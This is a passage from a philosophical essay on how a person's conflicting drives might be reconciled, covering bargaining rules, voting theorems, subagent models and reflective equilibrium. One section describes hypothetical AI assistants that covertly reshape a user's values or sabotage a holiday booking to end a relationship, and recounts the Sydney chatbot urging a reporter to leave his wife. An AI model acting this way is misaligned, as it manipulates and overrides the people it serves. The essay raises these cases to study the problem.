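Hanson pointed out in the comments that the master is slow to notice when the slave's values need adjusting and adjusts them imprecisely, while the slave suffers because it can't foresee its own changes of heart. Both could gain if the slave held values closer to the master's, which would need adjusting less often. The mathematician, for example, might settle early on a field that is both interesting and well regarded, and never suddenly decide that mathematics is a waste of time. The slave could keep its illusion of control, which matters only to the slave. The drawback is that hypocrisy attracts allies. An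 agent that sincerely professes finer values than it acts on would lose some allies if the slave's values moved closer to the master's.

This explains why the two might want to get along, but only the slave changes what it wants. The master goes on wanting health, sex, status and power. A real reconciliation can be uneven, but a settlement in which only the weaker side ever changes looks more like the result of the master's power to rewrite the slave.

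Wei Dai accepted that the master and the slave would want to get along in daily life. He then asked whether the slave would have an ethical obligation to respect the master's preferences if it had a chance to take over completely before the master could respond, perhaps by building a powerful AI with values that the slave chose. Hanson found a takeover hard to imagine without a complete redesign of the human mind, since neither half can function without the other. When pressed, he said it was hard to have reliable opinions about such a redesign.

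He didn't answer the question, but he did point out that the compromise lasts because each side has to put up with the other. If the slave no longer needed the master, Hanson's reasons for compromise would mostly disappear, and the master's preferences would need some other reason to count.

Yudkowsky, commenting on the same post, thought it had none. He described people as slaves whose master is dead. Evolution shaped the unconscious influences on them, but these no longer serve any coherent plan, so he felt no sympathy for the master and no need to treat it as a person. He also thought the influences are too large a part of the slave to rip out. Wei Dai answered that by "the master" he had meant the unconscious mind rather than evolution, since the unconscious mind changes people's interests in an apparently purposeful way.

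A takeover is easy to sympathise with if the slave happens to be altruistic at the time, but that sympathy comes from the altruism and has little to do with the slave being the conscious half of the mind. Suppose the master had instead recently given the slave a passion for model trains, and the slave built an AI that filled the world with them. Few people would then think that the slave had been entitled to ignore the master's interest in staying healthy.

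### Alexander's public relations office

Alexander (2010), in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, moved control over action from the conscious mind to the unconscious. In his version, the conscious mind works like a public relations agency. The unconscious wants sex, status and survival, but these goals aren't popular with other people. It therefore convinces a small, isolated area of the mind that its goals are all admirable, and lets that area do the talking. Nobody catches this area lying because it believes what it says.

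If people never acted on their admirable goals, others would stop trusting them, and the conscious mind would eventually notice. The unconscious therefore permits some good deeds, but only enough to keep up the belief that they hold these goals. This accounts for one kind of akrasia, which Wei Dai had left out of his model. Alexander recalls seeing a beggar and crossing the street. If the beggar had asked him for money, he would have had to give some or think himself less compassionate, and crossing let him avoid both. Once he realised this, he thought he was unlikely to do it again.

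A mind like this has already reached a compromise, but its conscious part doesn't know what the compromise is. The doctor might phone her father for ten minutes every Sunday because that is just long enough for her to keep thinking of herself as a good daughter. Her wish to be a good daughter would then cause no conflict only because she hadn't thought about what it required. Alexander suggests that the unconscious has reason to keep the conscious mind from reasoning too well, since the conscious mind might otherwise notice, for example, that its environmental principles require cycling to work. If someone with such a mind were asked whether all their drives were satisfied, they would sincerely say yes.

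Several readers disliked the model. One, JanetK, said she had never felt divided and thought of the brain as a single system in which some activity reaches awareness. Another compared the theory to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers once added to make planetary orbits fit. Alexander replied that he knew of no other model that tried to explain mental conflict comprehensively without skipping the difficult parts. In the earlier discussion of Wei Dai's post, the commenter pjeby had argued that neither half is really an agent. He compared the conscious mind to a graphics chip and thought the question of whose preferences are real was confused.

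These are fairly strong objections to the two models as psychology, but they don't remove the practical problem. Even if the drunk's mind is undivided, he says he wants his family back and he keeps drinking, so anyone who wants to help him has to decide what to treat as his preference.

### People who are not aligned with themselves

Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) raise the same problem without assuming that a mind has just two halves. AI alignment researchers often describe their goal as an AI that does what a person wants. *The self-unalignment problem* asks whether the person herself does what she wants, and argues that the answer is either unclear or no on most definitions of alignment.

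It illustrates this with a toy model of a person, who has

- parts p₁, p₂, …, pₙ with different goals, which may or may not behave like agents,
- one world model, meaning a set of beliefs about how things are and what would happen, which all the parts share, and
- an aggregation rule Σ, which turns what the parts want into actions, given those beliefs.

"What the person wants" could mean the output of Σ, what the individual parts want, or the output of a better rule that is Pareto-optimal. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would give one part more of what it wants without giving another part less.

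Suppose the doctor spends eight of her ten hours at the lab and two watching television, which satisfies none of her three drives. On the first reading, she wants eight hours of research and two of television. On the second, there is no single thing she wants, because one part of her wants all ten hours for research and the others want as many as they can get for rest and for her father. The third reading rules out the television, because she could rest during those two hours without taking time from research or her father.

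Pareto-optimality rules out little besides waste. If three drives share ten hours and each always wants more, every way of dividing all ten hours is Pareto-optimal. That includes giving all ten to research, since any change would take time away from it. A Pareto-optimal rule can therefore suppress two of the three drives. A theorem by Andrew Critch also implies that influence tends to shift towards the parties whose beliefs predict events best, so a bargain that starts out fair may not stay fair.

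### Two assistants that go wrong

An AI that follows the first reading serves whatever the person's rule produces. In the post's example, someone asks an AI assistant to help her be more productive at work. The assistant works out that she would probably get more done, at least for a while, if she stopped caring about friends, family, sports and art. It may understand that she doesn't really want to stop caring about them, but it does what she asked. Kulveit and Hadshar add that a system that learns well will discover the parts and the rule behind a person's requests, and may then win more approval by changing them. If the doctor asked for help with her deadline, such an assistant could weaken her guilt, and she would probably thank it afterwards.

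An AI that follows the second reading serves the parts of the person's mind and replaces the person's rule with its own. Suppose someone asks such an AI for a nice place to go on holiday with their partner. The AI simulates years of the person's inner dialogue and concludes that only a fear of living alone keeps the couple together, and that on reflection the person would want to leave. It then books somewhere horrible so that the couple will quarrel and break up.

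The productivity assistant treats the request as final and harms the parts of the person that the request left out. The holiday assistant defers to the parts instead and ignores how the person had weighed them. Its diagnosis might be right, but the person hadn't decided to break up, and having parts that would favor a breakup doesn't amount to deciding on one.

Therapists can make both mistakes. A therapist would resemble the first assistant if they simply helped the doctor stop caring about research because she had complained about overwork, and the second if they decided that she secretly resented her father and steered her into a quarrel with him. An IFS therapist has some protection against both mistakes, because they ask each part that appears what it fears and go no further without permission. But this process takes months and the doctor can object at any point, whereas the holiday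 assistant simulates those months without ever asking her.

Alternatively, an AI could learn the whole system, including the parts, the rule and the beliefs, and then give all of it more computing power. Kulveit and Hadshar doubt that the parts would grow in proportion, because some values are harder to compute than others. Counting papers to measure the doctor's progress toward her ambition is much easier than working out what would make her father's last years good.

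If nobody decides which wishes count, almost any behavior can pass as doing what someone wanted. The post discusses Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which declared its love for a New York Times reporter and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. He presumably wanted to stay with her, but he arguably also wanted the shocking, memorable story that Sydney gave him.

### Preferences about preferences

A natural suggestion is to let the person decide which of her preferences should count. The doctor also has views about her drives, sometimes called meta-preferences. If she wishes she cared less about research, a helper could treat her ambition as less truly hers.

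Kulveit and Hadshar think that this only moves the conflict up a level. A person can adjust her drives to fit her meta-preferences, and her meta-preferences to fit her drives, until they support each other. Such a combination is a fixed point, meaning that further adjustment doesn't change it, and humans probably have many of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the doctor gives research 55 percent of the weight in her decisions. She admires dedicated scientists slightly more than devoted daughters, so she wishes she cared more about research, and she gradually comes to, until she reaches 80 percent and is content. If she had started at 45 percent, she would have admired devoted daughters slightly more, drifted down to 20 percent and been content there. She would approve of how she turned out in either case, but which way she went would depend on a small difference at the start, perhaps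 due to one good week at the lab.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, was happy to accept this. He thought that plenty of the fixed points are good, and that any process supposed to find a single correct one must be putting "its thumb on the scales". He thought people should instead build a way of reasoning that they trust by their own standards, and that they would then end up somewhere fine. Kulveit answered that he was less worried about several fixed points existing than about people starting a process they don't understand and ending in a bad place. He would expect a reasonable result from humans who deliberated for thousands of years, but not from a series of language models that each decided how to train the next.

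Steiner is probably right that the doctor could live well at 20 percent or at 80. His advice works less well when the standards are in dispute. Huck's meta-preferences supported his conscience, and by his own standards, the way of reasoning that favored reporting Jim was the trustworthy one.

### Who is a party to the settlement?

Before drives can reach an agreement, something has to determine which drives take part and what each is entitled to. A drive might get only a hearing, or also a share of the outcome, or a veto. IFS gives every part that appears a hearing and lets the Self decide the shares. It excludes burdens and anything that never appears in a session. These may be good choices, but the therapist and client make them before integration begins, so they can't be a result of it.

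The number of parties also matters. If the doctor's three drives get equal shares, each gets three hours and twenty minutes. But what she calls guilt might be two drives, a fear that her father feels forgotten and pleasure in his company. With four drives, each gets two and a half hours, so her father gets five, even though only the count has changed. Hanson's remark that there are many useful ways to divide up a mind is therefore a problem for any rule that depends on the number of parts.

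Asking the drives afterwards whether they are satisfied won't show which drives were left out. In Filan's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a 2024 podcast interview, Kulveit discusses what is wrong with a cult. Its members approve of what they are doing and want what the cult wants, yet they seem to have lost some of their ability to act for themselves. He thinks nobody yet has good mathematics for this relation between a whole and its parts. He sees something similar within a person, where one part can rule as a dictator. Someone can also grow up, decide that certain childhood preferences were foolish, and delete them from the "ruling coalition", and the preferences that remain will naturally approve of the change.

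The drives can't settle the question by voting either, because someone would first have to decide which drives can vote. Korsgaard's hundred people had a similar problem when they disagreed about whether the majority should rule, but they agreed on who belonged to the group.

Therapy can usually manage without a full answer because its settlements are easy to revise. If the doctor overlooked a drive, it may make her late for lunch months later, and she can then ask why. None of her drives can permanently exclude the others, but Wei Dai's slave could do so with its powerful AI, and so could an assistant that had learned to change what she wants. A drive left out of such a process would have no later chance to affect behavior, so whoever ran the process would have to choose correctly the first time which drives to include.

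## When drives bargain, which ones lose influence?

A drive can take part in a settlement and still get nothing from it. Whether this happens depends largely on the aggregation rule, and two rules that both sound fair can produce very different results for the same drive.

Suppose for now that only research and rest compete for the doctor's ten free hours. Each values its own hours linearly, so the tenth hour is worth as much to it as the first. Research has a weight of 0.6 in her decisions and rest has 0.4. If research gets r hours, rest gets 10 − r.

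One rule adds up the weighted values and chooses the largest total:

0.6r + 0.4(10 − r) = 4 + 0.2r

Every extra hour of research raises the total by 0.2, so the doctor spends all ten hours at the lab. A second rule multiplies the values and uses the weights as exponents:

r^0.6 × (10 − r)^0.4

This product is zero if either drive gets nothing. It reaches its maximum of about 5.1 when research gets six hours and rest gets four. The rule is a weighted version of John Nash's 1950 solution to bargaining problems.

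Under the sum rule, the drive to rest gets none of the time even though it has 40 percent of the weight. Small changes to the example also affect the two rules differently.

| Change to the example | Sum: research, rest | Product: research, rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 0 | 6, 4 |
| Research's weight falls to 0.49 | 0, 10 | 4.9, 5.1 |
| Rest counts each of its hours double | 0, 10 | 6, 4 |
| Research would keep five hours if there were no deal | 10, 0 | 8, 2 |
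| Each drive values the square root of its hours | 6.9, 3.1 | 6, 4 |

The last row shows that adding doesn't always leave the weaker drive without influence. If each extra hour is worth less than the one before, maximizing the sum also divides the time. Rest is probably like this, since the first hour on the sofa after a hard week is worth much more than the tenth. The danger that a drive loses all influence is greatest with drives whose desire for more never weakens.

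### Harsanyi's case for adding

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding utilities that is hard to reject. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three conditions, which concern lotteries (options with uncertain results).

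1. Each member of the group ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
2. The group as a whole also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
3. If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If some member also finds it strictly better, so does the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a sum of the members' utilities, once someone has chosen a suitable scale for each.

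To see why, suppose a coin toss gives research all ten hours on heads and rest all ten on tails. Each drive gets five hours on average, and because it values hours linearly, it values the toss exactly as much as a certain five hours. By condition (3), the doctor must then be indifferent between the toss and an even split. By condition (2), the toss is worth exactly the average of its two results, so an even split is also worth that average and can't be better than both. Biased coins extend the argument to every other split. A doctor who meets the conditions must want only research, want only rest, or not care how she divides the hours.

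She might object that she simply likes an even split. The LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* discusses this kind of objection for Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI has to combine many people's preferences. It argues that an AI with an extra concern for equality could make a choice that everyone opposes. Similarly, if the doctor cares enough about evenness, she will prefer a certain 4.9 hours for each drive, with 12 minutes wasted, to a coin toss that gives each an expected five hours, even though both drives would prefer the toss.

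This is a good argument against sacrificing hours to fairness, but it doesn't show that the sum treats the drives fairly. In the comments, a reader imagines two agents, one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and one that wants to turn it into staples. Each would have a 30 percent chance of winning a fight. A settlement that left neither worse off would have to rank an even lottery above the certainty of either result, which condition (2) forbids. Similarly, if rest currently gets a few hours by making the doctor too tired to work, it would have no reason to accept a settlement that gave it none.

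Another reader points out that the theorem assumes a fixed set of members with fixed preferences. That is a reasonable simplification for voters in an election, but integration is supposed to change the drives' preferences. If the doctor judged a change by the new total, she could improve her score by making her wish for rest easier to satisfy, or by getting rid of a drive that is hard to satisfy.

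The theorem also doesn't specify how large the weights should be. The economist Lasse Mononen explains in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that, within Harsanyi's framework, the weights can't be separated from the scales of the utilities. In the doctor's case, counting each hour of rest double has the same effect as doubling rest's weight, and either change takes research from ten hours to none. So her choices can't show whether rest matters a lot to her or is just measured in large units.

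### Garrabrant's case for multiplying

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who has worked on AI safety, prefers the product because it doesn't require putting the drives on a common scale. If each hour of rest counts double, every timetable's score rises by the same factor, so the best timetable stays the same.

He also shows that the product reconciles two moral ideals. A utilitarian maximises the weighted sum, while an egalitarian makes the worst-off member as well off as possible. Both accept any product solution on some choice of scales. In the doctor's case, we can measure research in units of six hours and rest in units of four. The weighted sum is then 1 however she divides the time, so a utilitarian has no objection to six hours of research and four of rest. An egalitarian requires that division, because any other leaves one drive below 1.

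Bargaining this way means giving up the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under that axiom, someone who prefers A to B must still prefer A when there is a fixed chance that C will happen instead of either. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the doctor will spend all ten of her hours next week at a conference, which counts as research. She has to plan how to use those hours if the conference doesn't happen.

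Without the conference, the product is much higher for six hours of research and four of rest than for ten hours of rest, which would leave research with nothing. Over the whole gamble, her preference between these plans reverses. Planning six and four gives research an expected eight hours and rest two, for a score of about 4.6, while planning ten hours of rest gives each drive an expected five, for a score of 5. The best plan is two hours of research and eight of rest, which brings the expected hours back to six and four.

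Garrabrant sees nothing irrational in this, because caring about fairness means caring about what each side would have received if things had gone differently. He thinks the doctor should keep to her plan even after she learns that the conference is cancelled. If she does, she won't want to pay to change it, so nobody can exploit her. But research gets only two hours this week because of a conference that never took place. A drive that reacts to actual hours could reasonably feel cheated, and the doctor would need some restraint to keep to the plan.

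One can keep the axiom by describing outcomes more fully, so that "ten hours of rest after a fair chance of a conference" counts as a different outcome from ten hours of rest in an ordinary week. This works, but if every past possibility can count as part of an outcome, the axiom no longer rules out very much.

*Total utilitarianism is fine*, another post from the same discussion, objects that members with linear utilities don't prefer the safe split themselves. A drive that values hours linearly likes a 40 percent chance of ten hours as much as a certain four. If the doctor insists on giving rest its four hours every week, she is acting on her own preference for safety. This seems right, and it makes the choice between the rules matter less than the table suggests. If rest would much prefer a certain four hours, its values aren't linear and the sum may well give it some time. The stronger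 reason to use the product is that the doctor has no reliable way to set the scales, and a mistake under the sum can leave a drive with no time at all.

Maximizing the product can also give a poor result when it is applied to too narrow a set of options. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* imagines Alice and Bob dividing tokens that are worth more to Bob. Splitting the tokens leaves both worse off than giving them all to Bob and having him pay Alice. Drives can't pay each other money, but the doctor could make a similar trade by giving research all ten hours each week until the summer and giving rest the whole of August. She would miss that bargain if she considered only how to divide this week's ten hours.

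### When a drive predicts badly

Both rules so far keep the weights fixed. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the mathematician Andrew Critch showed that fixed weights are wasteful when the parties disagree about the facts. He considers two players who build a machine to act for both of them. Each player has its own goals and beliefs, and knows what the other believes.

In his main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will look red to the robot, while Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. They could split the cake equally, for 20 units each, or agree that Alice gets it all if it looks red and Bob gets it all if it looks green. Under the second agreement, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 units by their own beliefs, so both prefer it, although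 neither cares about the color of cakes.

Critch proves that any Pareto-optimal policy has to settle bets of this kind. The machine judges each player's prospects by that player's own beliefs, and gives player i a weight proportional to

wᵢ × Pᵢ(observations so far)

where wᵢ is the starting weight and Pᵢ is the probability that the player gave to what the machine has in fact observed. If the players share all their beliefs, the weights never shift and the result is Harsanyi's sum. The same holds for more than two players, as Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, note in a later version of the argument.

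Suppose the doctor's drive towards research and her concern for her father start with equal weights. Every Friday for ten weeks, she sees whether an experiment has worked. Research gave a probability of 0.8 to each result that actually occurred. Her concern for her father knows nothing about experiments and gave each result 0.5. After one week, the weights stand at 0.8 to 0.5, or about 62 percent to 38. After ten weeks, the ratio is

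(0.8 ÷ 0.5)^10 = 1.6^10 ≈ 110

so research has about 99 percent of the weight. If both drives value hours linearly, her father loses his hours even sooner. Research takes all ten after the first Friday.

Nothing in those ten weeks showed that the doctor's father matters less. He is just as old and lonely, but the drive that cares about him lost influence because it couldn't forecast cell cultures. If she had spent the ten weeks at his house, that drive would probably have made the better predictions. A drive gets more chances to win when its concern fills her days, so time at the lab could lead her to spend even more time there.

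A defender of the theorem can answer that nobody cheated the losing drive. Both drives accepted the bet because each expected, given its own beliefs, to do better than by refusing. But relying on those beliefs is the weak point of this defense. Greaves mentions an objection by Mongin and d'Aspremont to Pareto principles such as Harsanyi's condition (3). They argue that individuals are sovereign over their tastes, but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. The cake example supports their objection. Whatever color the cake turns out to be, the bet produces 30 units in total, while sharing would have produced 40. Each player expects 27 units only because both are confident about the color, and one of them is wrong.

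The bet also reveals a problem with the consent test. The concern for her father would have accepted this process in advance, yet it has lost nearly all its influence. A drive's consent to a process therefore doesn't guarantee that the process will do justice to what the drive cares about.

Critch adds that if people's minds worked roughly like this, the shift might feel to them like finding the answer to a moral question. The doctor might sincerely say she has come to see how much her research matters, even though the shift happened only because some experiments went as one drive expected.

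It isn't clear that minds work like this. The theorem describes what parties with lasting disagreements would agree to, and gives no evidence that drives make such agreements. In the toy person of the self-unalignment problem, all the parts share one world model, so their weights would not change. A real brain may be in between, if Sotala is right that it keeps many beliefs separate until something brings them together. Critch and Russell point out that such a contract helps only if the parties keep to it after the bets are settled. The doctor's guilt breaks the contract if it returns on Sunday evening. She would do better to trust her research drive about experiments without giving it more of her weekend each time it is right.

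### When drives vote

The doctor can use a sum or a product only if she knows how strongly each drive wants something. If she knows only which options each drive prefers, she is more like someone counting ballots. Suppose she has one free Sunday, and three drives rank the ways she could spend it.

| Drive | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Lab | Home | Father |
| Rest | Home | Father | Lab |
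| Guilt | Father | Lab | Home |

Research likes a day at home because she works better on Monday after one. Guilt prefers the lab to home because the lab at least helps patients. Two of the three drives prefer the lab to home, two prefer home to time with her father, and two prefer time with her father to the lab. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, and whoever chooses which pair to vote on first can decide the result.

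In a 1954 study, the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen had circular preferences, which is what we would expect if they chose whichever partner was better in two of the three.

Kenneth Arrow had already proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn the members' rankings into one complete and consistent ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

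- It works for any combination of rankings.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No member is a dictator, whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied the theorem to a single person in 1986, treating the person as a set of facets, each with its own ranking. Gregory Kavka argued in 1991 that someone who judges options on several dimensions can face the same difficulty as a group of voters, so individual choice may be no less problematic than collective choice.

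There are several ways to avoid this problem with drives. The first condition is too demanding if their rankings follow a pattern. Suppose the only question is how many of the ten hours the doctor spends at the lab. The favorite number is ten for research, four for guilt and two for rest, and each drive ranks a number lower the further it is from its favorite. Four hours, the middle favorite, then beats every other number in a majority vote. The economist Duncan Black showed that the middle favorite always wins when an odd number of voters have preferences that follow this pattern.

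Even if the doctor knows that her guilt strongly opposes a Sunday at home while her drive to do research only slightly favors the lab, the third condition doesn't let her take this into account. Many economists thought such comparisons between citizens were meaningless. They seem easier within one mind, since the doctor feels both drives and has to trade one against the other every week. But she is comparing how strong the drives are, and a drive may be strong because of an old fear.

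The ban on dictators is a good rule for drives too, provided that "dictator" means what Arrow meant, someone whose preference decides every choice. A craving that determined every choice in an addict's life would be a dictator in this sense. Thirst can rightly override everything else in a desert without being one, because it doesn't determine which paper the doctor reads first.

Finally, Arrow takes the rankings as given, but reconciliation changes them. If regular lunches with her father calm the doctor's guilt, the guilt may rank the lab last instead of a day at home. Home then beats both other options, and the circle disappears. A voting rule can't change the rankings this way, so reconciliation has to happen before the vote.

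### A committee with vetoes

The doctor could also give up on a complete ranking and act only when no drive objects. In *Why Subagents?*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that a committee whose members must all agree to a change can represent any preferences among finitely many options, as long as those preferences aren't circular.

A veto lets a weak drive keep only what it already has. If the doctor now spends five hours on each drive, rest can keep its five. If she spends all ten at the lab, rest has no hours to protect, and research can veto any change. Wentworth makes a similar point about markets, where traders never spontaneously redistribute their wealth. A commenter adds that the unanimity needn't be literal, because only some subagents are strong enough to block a decision. A weak drive in a real mind may therefore have no veto.

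Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) credits Nate Soares with convincing him that the members of such a committee can do better by merging. The post again uses pizza toppings as its example, but weekends work just as well. Suppose the doctor's drives score three kinds of weekend as follows.

| Weekend | Research | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted: at home, but answering lab emails | 2 | 1 |
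| Focused: one good morning's work, then nothing | 3 | 2 |
| Idle: no work at all | 1 | 3 |

Both drives prefer focused weekends to distracted ones. But suppose she can switch to focused weekends only from idle ones. The research drive vetoes the move from distracted to idle, and the rest drive vetoes the move from idle to focused, so her weekends stay distracted.

The drives could make a contract in which each sometimes gives up its veto. Suppose that without it, she would have 40 distracted, 30 focused and 30 idle weekends out of every hundred. If the research drive lets 20 distracted weekends become idle and the rest drive lets 20 idle ones become focused, she has 20 distracted, 50 focused and 30 idle. The number of idle weekends hasn't changed, and each drive has gained 20 points. In the post, the members give up their vetoes at random, with probabilities that keep the middle outcome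 as likely as before. The post argues that members will keep making such contracts until the committee behaves like a single agent with one utility function.

Merging drives is attractive because it removes waste, but a drive that gives up its veto also loses its protection. Suppose rest and research each start with five of ten hours, and each drive's utility is linear in its hours. By Harsanyi's argument, an agent with one utility function that respects both drives will never prefer a division of the hours to both extremes. Rest would refuse any weights that gave research all ten hours, and research would refuse the reverse. They could agree on a coin toss, but one of them would then lose all its hours for as long as the contract lasted. Merging also removes no waste in this dispute, because the number of hours is fixed and one drive can gain only what the other loses.

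The post notes that its argument assumes shared beliefs. If the research drive expects many chances to move from idle to focused and the rest drive expects few, they may not find probabilities that suit both, though they could then make bets as Critch's players do. The argument also assumes that members veto anything that looks worse at the next step. A more patient committee could allow any switch on which its members disagree, and refuse only to end up with something that all of them rank below an option they have already given up. It could then go from distracted to idle to focused weekends without a contract, and would never go back to distracted ones. So the drives don't seem to need to merge to avoid waste, and a person can keep her vetoes if her drives look far enough ahead.

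### Why drives exaggerate

Any rule that responds to what drives report gives them a reason to misreport. Critch lists this among the problems his theorem leaves open. A player may exaggerate how well it would do without an agreement so that the other side offers more, or misstate its beliefs so that the machine's decisions seem to matter more to it.

Under the sum, rest can go from no hours to ten by claiming to value each hour twice as much. That trick doesn't work under the product, but research can go from six hours to eight by convincing the doctor that it would take five hours whatever she decided. The product therefore favors a drive that can appear to lose little if there is no agreement.

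A drive can do this without planning to. If the doctor phones her father only when her guilt becomes unbearable, she rewards only unbearable guilt, and over the years she may learn to feel guilt mainly in that form. She could weaken the pattern by phoning on a fixed day, however she feels. IFS may help for a similar reason, because a part that is listened to when its feelings are mild gains less from intensifying them.

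Some rules remove the incentive to exaggerate altogether, and Richard Ngo makes such rules central to his idea of coalitional agency, in which a mind is a coalition of smaller agents. One such rule chooses the median of the drives' preferred options. If research wants ten hours at the lab, guilt wants four and rest wants two, the median is four. It stays at four if research demands twenty or rest demands zero, so neither gains by exaggerating. But the rule prevents exaggeration only by ignoring how much is at stake for each drive, so research gets four hours whether it would mildly like five or desperately wants all ten.

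## Does integration work like reflective equilibrium?

Bargaining and voting rules take each drive's aims as given, while reflective equilibrium lets a person revise any judgment or principle as they think. Reflective equilibrium therefore seems closer to reconciliation.

### How the method works

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) compares the sense of justice to the sense of grammar. Native speakers can tell whether a sentence is well formed without being able to state the rules. Rawls thinks people judge what is just in a similar way, and that a theory of justice should find principles that would lead to the same judgments.

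Someone who finds an attractive principle may decide that some of her judgments were wrong, which most speakers don't do when they see a grammar of their own language. Rawls says she is especially likely to revise a judgment if she can explain it in a way that undermines her confidence in it and the principle leads to a judgment she can now accept. The doctor met both conditions when she realised that she had invented the March deadline and was content to move it.

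Norman Daniels, who developed the method further, gives an example in an earlier entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Many people think at first that rationing medical care by age is as wrong as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everybody ages but people don't change race, so a health service can treat the young and old differently and still treat everyone equally over a lifetime. They may conclude that rationing by age is sometimes acceptable. This is very like reconciliation, because they still care about equality but have learned that it permits something they thought it ruled out.

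Narrow reflective equilibrium fits a person's principles only to her existing judgments. Daniels points out that one person's equilibrium may be utilitarian and another's libertarian, so the narrow form describes what people think without showing which of them is right. The wide form also draws on background theories about matters such as personal identity. Rawls doubted that anyone could examine every rival principle and argument, and he compared his own theory with a few familiar rivals.

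Daniels requires the background theories to have some support of their own, a requirement the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the independence constraint. Suppose the doctor defends her Sundays at the lab by pointing to the March deadline. If she believes in the deadline only because she already thinks she should be at the lab, that belief adds nothing to her case. The same check would be useful in therapy, because a drive can produce the beliefs that seem to justify it.

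### A model that a computer can run

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a formal model of the narrow form. A topic is a fixed list of sentences with logical links between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The model gives each combination of commitments and theory a score:

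score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

These are the weights in their main examples. For a list of N sentences, counting each sentence and its negation once, the three measures are as follows.

- Account is 1 − (a/N)², where a counts mismatches between her commitments and what the theory implies. A commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply adds 1, and an implied sentence that she hasn't accepted adds 0.3.
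- Systematicity is 1 − ((p − 1)/m)², where p is the number of principles and m is the number of sentences they imply, including themselves.
- Faithfulness is 1 − (f/N)², where f is the number of starting commitments that she has dropped or reversed.

She first keeps her commitments fixed and chooses the theory with the best score, then keeps that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that score best. She repeats these steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that no step lowers the score and that the process always ends.

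One of their examples has a structure that fits the doctor. Suppose she starts with five judgments.

- Most Sundays should go to the project.
- An experiment that can't wait comes before a family lunch.
- She should look after her health.
- She needn't drive her father to an appointment if a taxi would do.
- She owes him an apology for missing his birthday.

The principle "time should go where it does the most good" implies the first four judgments and neither implies nor rules out the apology. The principle "family comes first" implies that she should look after her health and apologise, but contradicts her judgments about the experiment and the taxi. Adding these two principles brings the list to seven sentences.

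In the first step, she adopts the principle about doing the most good and makes the apology a second principle. In the second, she accepts everything these two principles imply, including that family doesn't always come first. In the third, she removes the apology from her theory, because the gain in systematicity outweighs the loss in account. In the fourth, she stops believing that she owes an apology, because her theory no longer implies it. Nothing changes after that, and her commitments and theory match perfectly.

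The arithmetic shows why she drops it. With seven sentences, each way of dealing with the apology lowers one measure by (1/7)², or 1/49.

| What she does with the apology | Measure that falls | Loss in score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it up | Faithfulness | 0.10/49 ≈ 0.002 |
| Keeps it as an exception to her theory | Account | 0.35/49 ≈ 0.007 |
| Makes it a second principle | Systematicity | 0.55/49 ≈ 0.011 |

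So what she does with the apology depends on which weight is smallest. She would keep it as an exception if account had the smallest weight, and as a second principle if systematicity did.

### What faithfulness protects

The doctor gave up her belief about the apology although she had learned nothing that counted against it and her theory didn't contradict it. She gave it up because it was the one belief that her theory didn't imply, and each step on the way improved her score. Under Rawls's conditions for revising a judgment, she would probably have kept it because she had no explanation that undermined it, but the score has no term for explanations.

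In reflection on values, this is the counterpart of suppression. The apology disappears from her commitments in the model, but a real person might still feel the guilt behind it every Sunday evening while telling herself she had nothing to apologise for. If the guilt disappeared too, that would be elimination.

Catherine Elgin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns that beliefs in reflective equilibrium may support one another only because of "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations". She therefore thinks that initial commitments should have some presumption in their favor.

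But a strong presumption also protects bad commitments. If Huck gave faithfulness a high weight, he might never give up the belief that Jim is property. Michael DePaul argues that reflection should leave room for something like a moral conversion, in which a person rejects much of what she used to believe. Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues point out that whether it is depends on the weights, but they leave open whether the method, the topic, or the person reflecting should determine them. If the doctor sets the weights herself, her guilt and her ambition could easily favor different ones, and she would need some way to settle that conflict first.

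The faithfulness term does have one advantage over therapy, in that it always compares the result with the commitments the person started with. A client in therapy usually has only her memory of what she used to care about, and that memory may have changed along with her drives.

### Where the two processes match

| In reflective equilibrium | In integration | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Considered judgments | What the drives push for | A drive can push without being calm or confident |
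| Principles | The policy | A principle should explain judgments, but a timetable needn't explain anything |
| Background theories | What the person learns about her past and her situation | Small |
| Mutual adjustment | Hearing each drive and changing the policy | Drives often change slowly, and not always for reasons |
| Judgments and principles agree | No drive pushes against the policy | Judgments and principles can agree while a drive still pushes |

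The difference over principles may not matter much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the index to one of Rawls's later books defines reflective equilibrium without mentioning principles, as a state in which judgments at all levels of generality are in line. On that definition, the doctor can reach equilibrium without a theory of free time if she finds that her views about Sundays, birthdays and experiments fit together.

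### Should frightened judgments count?

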